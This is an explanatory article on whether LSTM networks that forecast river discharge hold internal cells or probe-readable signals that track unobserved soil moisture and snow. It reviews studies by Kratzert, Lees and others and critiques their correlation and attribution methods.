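# Neurons in forecasting networks that track unobserved physical variables such as soil moisture

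## How a network forecasts a river from the weather

Rainfall–runoff modelling is the branch of hydrology that predicts a river's flow from the weather over its catchment, the area whose water drains to one point. The flow past a gauge at that point is the discharge. For a long time the standard models were sets of equations for soil, snow and groundwater, which hydrologists tuned to each river in turn. Since about 2019, neural networks have predicted discharge more accurately than most such models across large samples of catchments. They learn to do this from records of past weather and discharge, without anyone writing in rules about soil or snow.

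Researchers who examined these networks after training found internal values that rise and fall with the water in the soil and the snow on the ground. Both variables are unobserved, meaning that neither is an input to the network or a target in its training. Researchers disagree about whether such a match means that the network has learned part of the physics of a catchment, or something much less. The answer depends a good deal on the network's inputs and outputs, and on what researchers compare its internal values with.

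### Weather in, discharge out

Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2018) used a typical set-up in *Rainfall–runoff modelling using Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) networks*. They trained networks on 241 catchments from CAMELS, a public collection of records for 671 US catchments with little human disturbance. For each day, each network received the catchment averages of precipitation, minimum and maximum temperature, solar radiation and vapour pressure (a measure of the moisture in the air). It predicted a single day's discharge from 365 days of these values, given in order. CAMELS also contains a daily estimate of the snow on the ground, which the researchers left out of the inputs.

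Hydrologists often divide discharge by the catchment's area so that it has the same unit as rain. A discharge of 10 mm per day from a catchment of 100 km² is a million cubic metres of water per day, or about 12 cubic metres per second.

One network can also serve many catchments if it receives some description of each. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, trained a single network on 531 US catchments, adding 27 fixed attributes of climate, vegetation, soil and terrain to the daily weather. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, did the same for 669 catchments in Britain with 21 attributes. Their daily inputs were precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration, which is the water that the air and plants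 would draw from the ground if water were plentiful. The attributes include soil texture but not how wet the soil is on any given day.

Most of these studies simulate rather than forecast, because they feed the network the weather that actually occurred. A working flood service has to use predicted weather, which contains errors. In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) describe a global network built at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts to handle these errors. They first trained it on 18,588 catchments with 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather and land conditions that a physical model produces from observations. They then trained it further on archived weather forecasts from 2016 to 2019 so that it could adapt to their errors. The network now turns a 180-day window of weather into ten days of discharge. The distinction between simulating and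 forecasting matters little for what such a network holds in memory, since the memory has to summarise past weather in either case.

### Why the same rain gives different flow

Rain on dry ground mostly soaks in. Once the soil is full, further rain has nowhere to go and runs off to the river. The effect is large. Ivancic and Shaw (2015), in *Examining why trends in very heavy precipitation should not be mistaken*, looked at 390 US catchments and asked how often rainfall in the top 1 percent produced discharge in the top 1 percent. Overall it did so 36 percent of the time, but the figure was 62 percent in wet periods and 13 percent in dry ones. (The wetness in that study came from a physical model, for reasons that will become clear below.)

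River flow also does not rise in proportion to soil moisture. CW3E's *Wet Antecedent Soil Moisture Increases Atmospheric River Streamflow Magnitudes Non-Linearly* (2025), a notice from a weather research centre in San Diego, summarises a study of more than 43,000 atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to the US West Coast. Across 122 catchments, peak discharge was on average 2 to 4.5 times higher when the soil was already wet. In most catchments, discharge rose sharply once soil moisture passed a threshold, which differed between catchments.

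Snow lengthens the delay between precipitation and river flow from days to months. TU Delft's *The rainfall-runoff process* contrasts the Meuse, which is fed by rain and varies greatly through the year, with the Rhine, whose source region stores winter precipitation as snow and releases it in spring. A model that used only today's weather would miss floods on the Meuse whenever moderate rain fell on saturated soil, and it could not account for high water on the Rhine in a dry, sunny week in May.

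A good forecast therefore needs memory, and hydrologists have a standard way of writing it down. They describe the catchment by its state, a list of the amounts of water in its stores (soil, snow, groundwater). Two equations then do the work:

$$S_t = f(I_t, S_{t-1})$$

$$O_t = g(I_t, S_t)$$

Here $I_t$ is the weather on day $t$, $S_t$ is the state and $O_t$ is the output, which is discharge. The function $f$ updates the stores from yesterday's stores and today's weather, and $g$ calculates the flow from the stores and the weather. Hydrologists tune the parameters of both functions to the catchment. This is called the state-space form, and its main advantage is that the model can use yesterday's state instead of the entire history of the weather.

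The simplest useful example is a soil bucket that keeps 90 percent of its water from one day to the next and passes the other 10 percent to the river. If $P_t$ is the day's rain, the two equations become $S_t = 0.9\,S_{t-1} + P_t$ and $O_t = 0.1\,S_t$. If 20 mm of rain falls once on an empty bucket, the bucket holds 20, 18, 16.2 and 14.58 mm on successive days, and the river receives 2, 1.8, 1.62 and 1.458 mm. If the bucket already held 80 mm when the same rain fell, the river would receive 10 mm on the first day instead of 2.

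This bucket has no threshold, because each new millimetre of rain adds the same amount of flow however much water the bucket already holds. Giving it a maximum capacity creates one, since rain that falls on a full bucket spills immediately. Hydrological models used in practice combine several such buckets, with limits and connections that their designers choose in advance.

### The LSTM, gate by gate

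The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a general design for sequences that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. It has the same overall form as the two equations above, but it learns the functions in training. It carries two vectors from each day to the next. The cell state $c_t$ is its memory, and each entry of that vector is called a cell. The hidden state $h_t$ is the part of the memory that the network passes to its output and to its own next step.

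On each day the network first computes a forget gate from the day's weather $x_t$ and yesterday's hidden state:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

The matrices $W_f$ and $U_f$ and the vector $b_f$ are learned, and the function $\sigma$ maps any value to a number between 0 and 1. (The gate $f_t$ is unrelated to the function $f$ of the state-space form.) The gate has one entry for each cell. An entry near 1 keeps the cell's content, and an entry near 0 erases it.

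Two further quantities control what enters the memory. The candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new content on offer, with values between −1 and 1, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it goes into each cell:

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

The memory update combines them, with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

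Last comes the output gate, which sets how much of each cell reaches the hidden state:

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

After the final day of the sequence, the network predicts discharge by taking a weighted sum of the entries of $h_t$ and adding a constant. The cell state affects the prediction only through the hidden state. If a cell's output gate stays near zero all winter, the cell can hold a large value with almost no effect on the predicted discharge until the gate opens. Researchers looking for water stores therefore usually examine $c_t$ rather than $h_t$.

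Training starts with random values for the learned numbers, then repeatedly compares predicted with observed discharge and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error. The error is calculated from discharge alone. The network in the 2018 study had two layers of 20 cells each, with about 5,400 learned numbers in total.

### One cell as a bucket

A single cell can behave like the soil bucket. Suppose rain is the only input, and all weights and biases are zero except a forget gate bias of 2.197 and a weight of 0.01 on rainfall $P_t$ in the candidate. The forget gate then stays at 0.9, the input gate stays at 0.5, and the candidate is $\tanh(0.01\,P_t)$, so the update is $c_t = 0.9\,c_{t-1} + 0.5\tanh(0.01\,P_t)$.

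| Day | Rain (mm) | Water in the bucket (mm) | Value of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.0987 |
| 2 | 0 | 18 | 0.0888 |
| 3 | 0 | 16.2 | 0.0799 |
| 4 | 0 | 14.58 | 0.0719 |

The last two columns differ only by a constant factor, about 203 mm of water per unit of the cell. Training does not fix this factor or even its sign, since a cell that runs from 0 down to −0.0987 works just as well if the output weight changes sign too. Any comparison between a cell and a store therefore has to ignore units and sign. The match is exact only for a single burst of rain, or for repeated bursts of the same size, because tanh flattens out. A day with 100 mm of rain would add about 23 percent less to the cell than five times what a 20 mm day adds.

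An LSTM can do more than a row of leaky buckets because its gates vary with the weather and the hidden state. In a cell that tracks soil water, the forget gate can drop on hot days, when evaporation dries the ground faster. The input gate can close as the cell fills, which acts as a limit on capacity. A cell that tracks snow needs a forget gate that stays almost fully open for months. With the gate at a constant 0.9, the cell loses half its content in under seven days. To keep half for 150 days, the gate has to average about 0.995, and it then has to fall quickly when the snow thaws.

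Kratzert and colleagues proposed this reading in 2018, comparing the forget gate to the emptying of a store, the input gate to its filling and the output gate to its outflow. They also showed one cell that appeared to follow snow. The analogy is helpful but incomplete, because no equation in the LSTM requires water that enters to leave again or remain in storage. In the bucket, 2 mm of water that leave the soil arrive in the river, whereas in the LSTM, what the forget gate removes vanishes and what the output gate reads out also stays in the cell. Some later variants of the LSTM impose the missing rule, which is called mass conservation.

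There is good evidence that an LSTM's long memory matters in practice. Older recurrent networks have only a hidden state, which they recompute in full every day, and they struggle to learn links between events more than about ten time steps apart. Kratzert and colleagues trained one of these networks and an LSTM of similar size on the same data from a snow-fed catchment in the Pacific Northwest. The older network predicted too much discharge in winter, when precipitation was accumulating as snow, and too little in the melt season. This result comes from one catchment, although they saw much the same in a dry one.

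Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, estimated how many days of past weather influenced each prediction for the same snow-fed catchment. Their method, integrated gradients, moves the inputs in small steps from zero to their actual values and adds up the output's response along the way, which gives every past day a share in the result. The influence reached back less than 10 to 20 days in late summer, but 140 to 150 days during snowmelt, roughly to the start of winter. The exact counts depend on a cut-off that the researchers chose by trial, but the seasonal contrast is too large for the cut-off to explain.

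The LSTM remains competitive with newer designs. *Evaluating Transformer and LSTM Frameworks for Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2026) reports modestly higher accuracy for an LSTM than for a Transformer, the design behind most current language models. However, the discharge data in that study came from the US National Water Model rather than river gauges.

### Two measures of a good match

For discharge, hydrologists mostly use the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE. It compares the squared errors of a model with those of a very lazy rival that predicts the average discharge every day:

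$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (Q_t^{\mathrm{model}} - Q_t^{\mathrm{obs}})^2}{\sum_t (Q_t^{\mathrm{obs}} - \overline{Q}^{\mathrm{obs}})^2}$$

A perfect model has an NSE of 1. A model with an NSE of 0 does no better than always predicting the average discharge, and there is no lower limit. Training for the smallest squared error is equivalent to training for the highest NSE on a single catchment, but not on many, because large errors on wet catchments would dominate the total. Kratzert and colleagues therefore scaled each catchment's errors by the variability of its own discharge.

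Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, reports a median NSE of 0.869 for an LSTM on 602 British catchments and 0.751 on 593 US ones. The global network of Taccari and colleagues has a median of 0.53, but it was tested on different catchments with forecast weather as input, so these scores can't be used to rank the two networks. Xia also built a model from explicit water stores, with no neural network inside, that reached 0.863 on the British catchments and 0.765 on the US ones. Models that work very differently inside can therefore predict discharge almost equally well, which hydrologists call equifinality, so we can't tell from accuracy alone what a network has learned.

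For a comparison between an internal value and a store, the usual measure is the correlation $r$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})(y_t - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation coefficient $r$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two series follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Its square is the share of the variance in one series that a straight-line fit to the other explains. A correlation of 0.84 therefore corresponds to 71 percent of the variance, not the 84 percent that Lees and colleagues give for their snow result.

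Comparing a cell with a physical variable requires a measure that ignores units and offsets, as correlation does. In the bucket example, the correlation between the cell and the water is exactly 1, but the NSE would be about −72 if someone read the cell's values as millimetres. Correlation can therefore be perfect even when the amount of water is completely wrong.

### The missing measurement

The two stores that matter most here are soil moisture and snow water equivalent. Soil moisture is the water held in the soil, usually over a stated range of depths. Hydrologists express it either as a fraction of the soil's volume or as a depth of water. For example, a 7 cm layer that is 30 percent water by volume holds 21 mm of water. Snow water equivalent is the depth of water that would result if all the snow melted.

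Soil moisture is difficult to measure over a whole catchment. Field sensors infer it from the electrical properties of the soil around them, which works well for a small volume at one spot. But the CAMELS catchments range from 4 to 25,000 km², and a valley floor can be soaked while the slope above it is dry. Measuring the average would require a dense network of sensors at several depths, and someone would still have to decide how deep the soil goes. Lees and colleagues note that catchment-scale soil moisture is hard even to define.

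Satellites can estimate soil moisture across the whole area because the microwaves they receive from the ground vary with its wetness. They detect moisture only in the top 5 to 10 cm of soil, and that depth varies with the surface's wetness and roughness. Converting the signal into water content also requires a model of how radiation passes through soil and vegetation.

Lees and colleagues relied mainly on ERA5-Land, a global reanalysis with a 9 km grid that gives snow and soil moisture, the latter in four layers down to 289 cm. Its values are complete in space and time and reach deeper than any satellite does. However, ERA5-Land takes in no soil moisture observations directly and computes the water in the ground from the weather. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert and colleagues also compared cells with calculated values, in their case the stores of an established hydrological model, and called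 this "far from optimal".

A high correlation in this literature therefore usually means that a network agrees with another model's estimate of soil water. Lees and colleagues point out that the weather data behind ERA5-Land are separate from those that trained their network. This rules out a shared data file as the cause of the agreement, although both datasets describe the same weather in the same places.

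There are three views on why the internal values of a network trained only on discharge follow soil moisture and snow. One is that the network has learned to represent these physical stores because predicting discharge well requires them. Another is that the weather inputs drive both the soil and the network, and would produce similar curves in almost any system with a memory. The third is that a learned value has no dependable physical meaning unless the designer builds that meaning into the network.

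## Single cells that follow snow and soil water

Researchers who think that networks learn to represent physical stores of water began by comparing one internal value from a trained network with the amount of water in a soil layer or a snowpack. Hydrologists were making such comparisons well before they adopted LSTMs, partly to answer the complaint that neural networks are black boxes.

### Three nodes on the River Test

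Wilby, Abrahart and Dawson (2003), in *Detection of conceptual model rainfall–runoff processes inside an artificial neural network*, examined a much simpler network than an LSTM. It was feed-forward, so it carried nothing over from one day to the next, and it had seven inputs and three hidden nodes (the units between the inputs and the output). To isolate one hidden node, they deleted the other two and recorded the network's output. They compared the resulting series with the stores and internal flows of a hydrological model of the River Test in southern England. Different nodes matched quickflow (water that reaches the river soon after rain), baseflow (the slow supply, mainly from groundwater) and a threshold in the model's soil moisture.

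Wilby and colleagues ran the same hydrological model on observed daily rain and evaporation, then trained the network to reproduce the model's discharge rather than discharge measured at a river gauge. The comparison is unusually clean because the stores existed in the process that generated the data and the researchers knew their values exactly. But the model was deliberately simple, and a real catchment doesn't consist of a few well-defined stores. The study is good evidence that a network can recover parts of a simple model from that model's output, which is a smaller achievement than recovering parts of a real catchment.

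*Neural Network River Flow Forecasting* (See, Shamseldin and Abrahart, 2005) described earlier experiments of this kind as proofs of concept and used observed discharge from the River Brosna in Ireland. Its network also had three hidden neurons. One followed the observed discharge closely, and the other two corrected it, with different effects at low and high stages of a flood. The researchers took this as a sign that the network reproduced different hydrological processes at different times. However, they compared the neurons with discharge and not with any store. The network also received earlier discharge as an input, so a neuron could follow the river fairly well just by passing on recent flow.

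### A cell that rises in frost

An LSTM has memory, so the value of one of its cells can build up over a winter. Kratzert and colleagues found such a cell by eye in their 2018 study, in a network for a catchment with snow. Over a 365-day sequence, the cell's value began to rise around day 60, when temperatures fell below 0 °C. It kept rising until about day 200, when the daily minimum climbed above freezing, and then dropped quickly. Between days 60 and 120, smaller fluctuations in the value coincided with temperatures moving back and forth around freezing. The researchers concluded that the network had "learned to model snow dynamics" although they had trained it only on discharge.

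They called this analysis preliminary, and they compared the cell only with temperature, which is one of the network's inputs. A cell that just counted freezing days would rise and fall on much the same dates whether 50 mm or 500 mm of water had fallen as snow. The daily snow estimate in CAMELS could have helped to distinguish such a cell from one that tracks the amount of snow, but the published comparison does not use it. The example is also one cell out of 40, in one catchment and one year.

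### Ten cells and three stores

In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert and colleagues used correlation instead of inspection by eye. They trained a separate LSTM, with a single layer of ten cells, for each of two catchments. The Clearwater River catchment in the Pacific Northwest gets more than half of its precipitation at temperatures below freezing, while the Little River catchment in California gets none of its precipitation below freezing. They had about 33 years of data and used the first 15 for training and the last 13 or so for testing.

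| | Clearwater River | Little River |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 3,357 km² | 105 km² |
| Precipitation falling below 0 °C | 56% | 0% |
| Share of baseflow in discharge | 66% | 44% |
| NSE in the test period | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Days of past weather with influence, dry summer | under 10 to 20 | 10 to 15 |
| Days of past weather with influence, seasonal peak | 140 to 150 | about 120 |

The last two rows come from the same estimate of influence that showed a long memory during snowmelt on the Clearwater. On the Little River, which has no snow, the memory also lengthens to about 120 days over the wet season. A memory of several months therefore does not by itself show that a network tracks snow, since slowly filling soil and groundwater also require a long memory.

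Kratzert and colleagues took their reference values from the Sacramento Soil Moisture Accounting model (SAC-SMA), coupled with the Snow-17 snow model. They compared the cells with time series of snow water equivalent, upper soil storage (which controls the fast response to rain) and lower soil storage (which feeds baseflow). The two soil series are sums of smaller compartments in SAC-SMA.

These reference values depend on discharge. The CAMELS team calibrated the Sacramento model to each river's observed flow ten times from different random starts, and kept the version with the smallest error. The reference stores are therefore the amounts of water that let one particular set of equations reproduce the flow. Kratzert and colleagues argued that the trends of such a well-studied model should be right, and said they wanted to test for correlation, not matching amounts. This is reasonable, but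 when a cell departs from the reference, the comparison can't show which of the two is wrong. Satellite observations could conceivably have provided a check. The code that Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues released for a conference talk on this work includes a script for downloading satellite data on snow cover, but the 2019 chapter compares the cells only with the hydrological model.

In both catchments, several cells correlated strongly with the upper and lower soil storage, and on the Clearwater some cells correlated strongly with snow. Most of the correlations were positive. The researchers plotted only those above 0.5, which corresponds to a quarter of the variance. Unexpectedly, the cells matched the lower storage much better on the Little River, although baseflow makes up a smaller part of the discharge there. Kratzert and colleagues wrote that they could not explain this.

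They still thought the correlations strengthened the hypothesis that the LSTM had gained "some general understanding of the runoff-generation processes". In the earlier talk, *Do internals of neural networks make sense in the context of hydrology?*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2018) had expected such findings to increase trust in neural networks, but stressed that expert knowledge of the modelled system remains necessary.

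Each reported correlation is a mean over all the 365-day sequences in the test period, with the correlation calculated separately within each sequence. Correlation ignores units and offsets, so the mean does not reflect differences in level or scale between sequences. For example, if a cell climbs to the same height every winter while the snow peaks at 300 mm in one year and 600 mm in the next, a sequence that covers either winter could still give a correlation of 1. A high mean therefore shows that a cell rises and falls at the right time of year, but not that its value is higher in years with more snow. The test period supplies roughly 4,700 sequences, one for each day, but they are not independent, because neighbouring sequences share 364 of their 365 days.

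### Which weather moves the snow cell

Correlation doesn't reveal what drives a cell. To find out, Kratzert and colleagues used integrated gradients, the method behind their estimate of how far back the influence of weather reaches. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, devised it to divide a network's output among its inputs. If $F$ is the output, $x$ the actual input and $x'$ a baseline for comparison, the share of input $i$ is

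$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope of $F$ with respect to input $i$ along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. Multiplying it by the change in input $i$ gives that input's share.

The slope at the end of the line would not be enough, because a network's output can flatten out before that point. Suppose $F(x) = \min(x, 1)$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the input's share would be zero. The average slope along the line is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct share of 1. In general, the shares of all inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

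Kratzert and colleagues set $F$ to the value of one cell on the last day of a sequence, rather than to the network's final output. The method then divides that value among 1,825 inputs (five weather variables on 365 days). They replaced the integral with a sum over 1,000 steps and used zeros as the baseline. They had normalised every input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so this baseline represents a year in which every day has the same average rain, temperature and sunshine.

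They chose cell 4 of the Clearwater network, which had the highest correlation with snow, and showed the result for one sequence. Precipitation had the largest positive shares, and solar radiation had negative ones. Minimum and maximum temperature also contributed. These inputs had an effect only on days around or below freezing. In October 1999, for instance, temperatures fell, the shares appeared and the cell's value began to rise. It fell again as the weather warmed, especially once the daily minimum passed 0 °C. The researchers thought the cell was behaving like a snow store, which cold precipitation fills and radiation possibly reduces through sublimation, the direct change from ice to vapour.

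This is better evidence than the curve from 2018, because a cell that only counted freezing days would not respond to precipitation. The evidence about radiation is weaker. Suppose a cell's value is $3p - 2s$, where $p$ is normalised precipitation and $s$ is normalised radiation. On a wet, dull day with $p = 2$ and $s = -1$, precipitation gets a share of 6 and radiation a share of 2. Radiation's share is positive because radiation was below average that day, even though more of it would lower the cell's value. Winter radiation in the Pacific Northwest is mostly below its annual mean, and a negative share on such a day implies that more radiation would, on average along the line, have raised the cell's value. The sublimation reading therefore works only for freezing days with above-average radiation, which occur mainly towards spring.

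Credit is also difficult to divide between precipitation and cold, because snow needs both. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example, $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, while a method that averages over the orders in which the inputs could change gives each input half. They concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective", but argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its class that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but they prove that other sets of conditions do single the method out. The choice of method affects the relative shares of credit given to precipitation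 and cold, but not the finding that cell 4 responds to precipitation in cold weather.

### A simulated catchment with known stores

When a cell and a calibrated model disagree, either could be wrong. In *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology*, Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by simulating the catchment as well. They used the Soil and Water Assessment Tool (SWAT), a common hydrological model, to produce 200 years of daily discharge for a watershed in Minnesota, with weather from SWAT's own weather generator. They trained an LSTM to predict the simulated discharge from six weather variables over 180 days, then correlated each of its 28 hidden features with the simulated soil water and snowpack.

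Some features correlated very highly with one of the two stores. The researchers plotted one feature beside soil water and another beside snowpack for a single simulated year, and concluded that an ordinary LSTM can learn to track these stores by itself. They also wrote that the agreement was "not very high", and that the snow feature declined much more gradually than the snowpack. The forget gate's value apparently did not fall fast enough at the thaw.

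Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the network needed far more training data, or that a standard LSTM is not well suited to such stores. Another possible explanation is that the cell state held a store accurately but the output gate distorted it. This could apply if their "hidden features" are entries of the hidden state, as the term suggests, because those entries have already passed through the output gate.

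Another result from the same study suggests that the network had only partly captured soil water and snowpack. The researchers trained two more LSTMs, one to predict soil water and one to predict snowpack, and fed their predictions into the discharge network. The efficiency on the test years rose from 0.62 to 0.73, and most of the gain came from soil water. (The paper's formula uses absolute instead of squared errors, so these values may not be comparable with NSE values elsewhere.) If the original network had already tracked soil water accurately, the extra input should have added little. But the soil water network began each 180-day sequence from its own previous estimate, so some of the improvement may reflect a longer memory.

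### The best of many cells

Khandelwal and colleagues plotted the features that correlated best out of 28, and Kratzert and colleagues chose cell 4 out of ten in the same way. Such a search will usually find some correlation, and when the variables are seasonal, it can find a very close match by chance.

Suppose a store and a cell both follow a yearly sine wave, and the cell's wave is equally likely to peak at any time of year. Their correlation over a full year is the cosine of the gap between their peaks, with the year counted as 360 degrees. The absolute value of the correlation exceeds 0.5 for two-thirds of possible gaps and 0.9 for 29 percent of them. With ten such cells whose timings are independent, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one has a correlation above 0.9 in absolute value.

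Snow has a more distinctive shape than this, because it is absent for much of the year. But a store that follows the upper half of a wave and is empty for the other six months still has a correlation of 0.92 with the complete wave. Real cells are neither pure waves nor independent of one another, so these figures are not estimates for any actual network. They show, however, that a correlation of 0.9 with a seasonal store is weak evidence that a cell tracks that store when a researcher has chosen the cell for its correlation. Choosing the cell on some years and testing it on others would rule out chance matches due to noise, but not matches due to the season, which repeats every year. Cell 4's response to precipitation in cold weather is more informative than its rank among the ten.

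Cells rarely match stores one to one. Kratzert and colleagues found several cells that followed the same store and several that followed both soil storages. They took this to mean that the network was larger than it needed to be, and suggested that hydrologists could use the information to restrict it. The overlap also makes labels such as "snow cell" less definite, because a cell that correlates with both soil storages may track one of them, their sum, or something else that rises in the same wet months. The labels may also not hold after retraining, since Kratzert and colleagues noted in 2018 that small LSTMs are quite sensitive to their random starting values.

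Checking cells one at a time can also miss a store that the network represents across several cells. Suppose the amount of water in the soil equals the sum of $N$ cells that vary independently and by the same amount. Each cell then has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{N}$ with the store, which is 0.71 for two cells, 0.5 for four and 0.45 for five. With a cut-off of 0.5, no cell would qualify if the store were spread over five, although the memory would contain it exactly. Training on discharge doesn't rule this out, because the network predicts flow from a weighted sum over all its cells. However, each forget gate entry acts on a single cell, so a slow store may tend to have its own cells. How far that happens has to be tested. To find a store that is spread out, researchers have to fit a weighted sum of all the cells at once, as a linear probe does.

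## Reading soil moisture from the whole cell state

Lees and colleagues fitted linear probes of this kind to one LSTM with 64 cells, after training it to predict discharge in 669 British catchments. They borrowed the method from language research, where computer scientists use probes to test whether a network's internal values encode properties such as parts of speech. Kratzert and colleagues had examined a separate small network for each of two catchments, but Lees and colleagues wanted to know whether they could use a single formula to estimate soil moisture from one network's memory in every catchment.

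### Fitting the probe

They trained the LSTM to predict discharge in the usual way, then froze its weights. They ran the network over the weather records and saved the 64 cell state values for each catchment and day. They paired each set of values with the matching ERA5-Land estimates, averaged over the catchment's area. They used a separate probe for each of the five variables, which were moisture in four soil layers and snow.

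Each probe is a weighted sum of the cells plus a constant:

$$\hat{s}_{i,t} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{64} \beta_j\, c_{i,t,j}$$

Here $c_{i,t,j}$ is the value of cell $j$ in catchment $i$ on day $t$, $\beta_j$ is the weight of that cell, and $\hat{s}_{i,t}$ is the estimated soil moisture or snow. All catchments share the weights and the constant $b$, so these have no catchment index. Lees and colleagues expected a network that had learned a general concept of soil moisture to store it the same way in every catchment. Before fitting, they subtracted the mean over all catchments from the ERA5-Land values and divided by the standard deviation, so a value of zero is the British average.

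They chose the weights by elastic-net regression, which minimises the squared error plus two penalties on the size of the weights. In the notation used here, the objective that Lees and colleagues give is

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i,t}\left(\hat{s}_{i,t} - s_{i,t}\right)^2 + \alpha\rho\sum_j |\beta_j| + \frac{\alpha(1-\rho)}{2}\sum_j \beta_j^2$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $s_{i,t}$ is the ERA5-Land value. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the overall strength of the penalties and $\rho$ sets the balance between them. Lees and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and $\rho = 0.15$, which multiplies the sum of absolute weights by 0.15 and the sum of squared weights by 0.425.

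The penalty on absolute weights, known as the lasso, removes cells that contribute little. Each unit of weight costs the same however small the weight already is, so a cell has to reduce the error by enough to justify having any weight at all. With these settings, a cell gets a weight of exactly zero unless its covariance with whatever the other cells leave unexplained is above 0.15 in absolute value. (Covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.)

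Ridge, a penalty on squared weights, spreads weight across similar cells. Suppose two cells are identical and the best total weight is 0.6. The lasso penalty is the same whether one cell has all the weight or each has 0.3. The ridge penalty is smaller when they share the weight equally, because the sum of squares is then 0.18 instead of 0.36.

Lees and colleagues had reason to expect such copies because they trained the LSTM with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages it to store the same information in more than one place. A referee, Lukas Gudmundsson, asked how many independent signals the 64 cells contained. In their reply, *Response to Reviewers for Manuscript*, published in February 2022, Lees and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which replaces the cells with uncorrelated weighted sums of them, ordered by how much variance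 each captures. The first 22 sums held 80 percent of the variance, which gives an idea of how much the cells overlap. They found no obvious cutoff for the number of signals, and warned that a cell can vary very little and still matter to the network, for instance by acting as a switch.

They also mentioned that LSTMs like theirs often contain something like a counter, a cell whose value rises with each day of the sequence. This cell is useful to the network but corresponds to nothing in the catchment, so it would be a mistake to give every cell a physical label.

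Gudmundsson also wondered whether ordinary regression without penalties would do as well, given the huge number of data points. Lees and colleagues replied that they had tried it and it performed poorly, giving every cell a weight close to zero and producing a flat prediction. This is strange because ordinary regression minimises only the squared error, so its error on the fitting data can't be larger than that of the elastic net with the same cells. Overlapping cells also usually produce large weights of opposite sign, not tiny ones. The failure probably came from the software or the data preparation, and is not evidence about what the cells contain.

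### Four soil depths, snow and a satellite

For each catchment, Lees and colleagues correlated the probe's estimates with the target over time, then took the median across catchments. They also fitted a probe to soil moisture from ESA CCI, a European Space Agency product that blends estimates from several satellites.

| Target of the probe | Median correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5-Land soil moisture, 0–7 cm | 0.85 | 72% |
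| ERA5-Land soil moisture, 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 81% |
| ERA5-Land soil moisture, 28–100 cm | 0.89 | 79% |
| ERA5-Land soil moisture, 100–289 cm | 0.77 | 59% |
| ERA5-Land snow, 33 snowy catchments | 0.84 | 71% |
| ESA CCI soil moisture | 0.64 | 41% |

The shares in the last column are the squares of the correlations. Lees and colleagues treat the snow correlation itself as the share, and they may have done the same in the abstract, which reports "R2>0.8". $R^2$ normally means the share of variance explained, and by that measure only the median for the 7–28 cm layer reaches 0.8. If the abstract's figure is the plain correlation, it fits the snow result and every soil layer except the deepest.

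The soil results are still strong. A probe has only 64 weights and one constant, while the 669 catchments supply almost a quarter of a million pairs for every year of data, so it can memorise little of its targets. Each correlation also covers a catchment's whole record, so it partly reflects differences between wet and dry years, unlike the correlations that Kratzert and colleagues averaged over separate 365-day sequences.

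The table of soil results in Lees and colleagues covers the training period, so it doesn't show how well the probe works on new years. The difference may be slight for a probe this small. It is less clear whether the snow results come from training or test data, because the paper describes 1998–2008 as the test period in one passage and as the training dataset in another. Both descriptions could be right if the LSTM wasn't trained on those years and Lees and colleagues then used them to fit the probe.

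A tougher test would be to fit the probe on some catchments and apply it to others, as Lees and colleagues suggest for future work. This would show directly whether the formula works in new places, which is their stated reason for using a single formula.

They write that the LSTM models shallow soil better than deep soil, and suggest that shallow soil moisture is more closely related to discharge. The medians support this only in part, since the top 7 cm score lower than the two layers beneath. Another possible cause of the deepest layer's low score is that the network begins each sequence with an empty memory and receives only 365 days of weather data. It therefore has no information about a drought that ended before then, while soil two metres down may still be recovering from it.

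#### Snow in 33 catchments

The snow probe worked only after Lees and colleagues restricted it to the 33 catchments where more than 5 percent of precipitation falls as snow. These are mostly in the Grampians and the Pennines. When they fitted a snow probe to all 669 catchments, every weight was zero and the probe detected nothing. They attributed this to the small number of catchments with significant snow.

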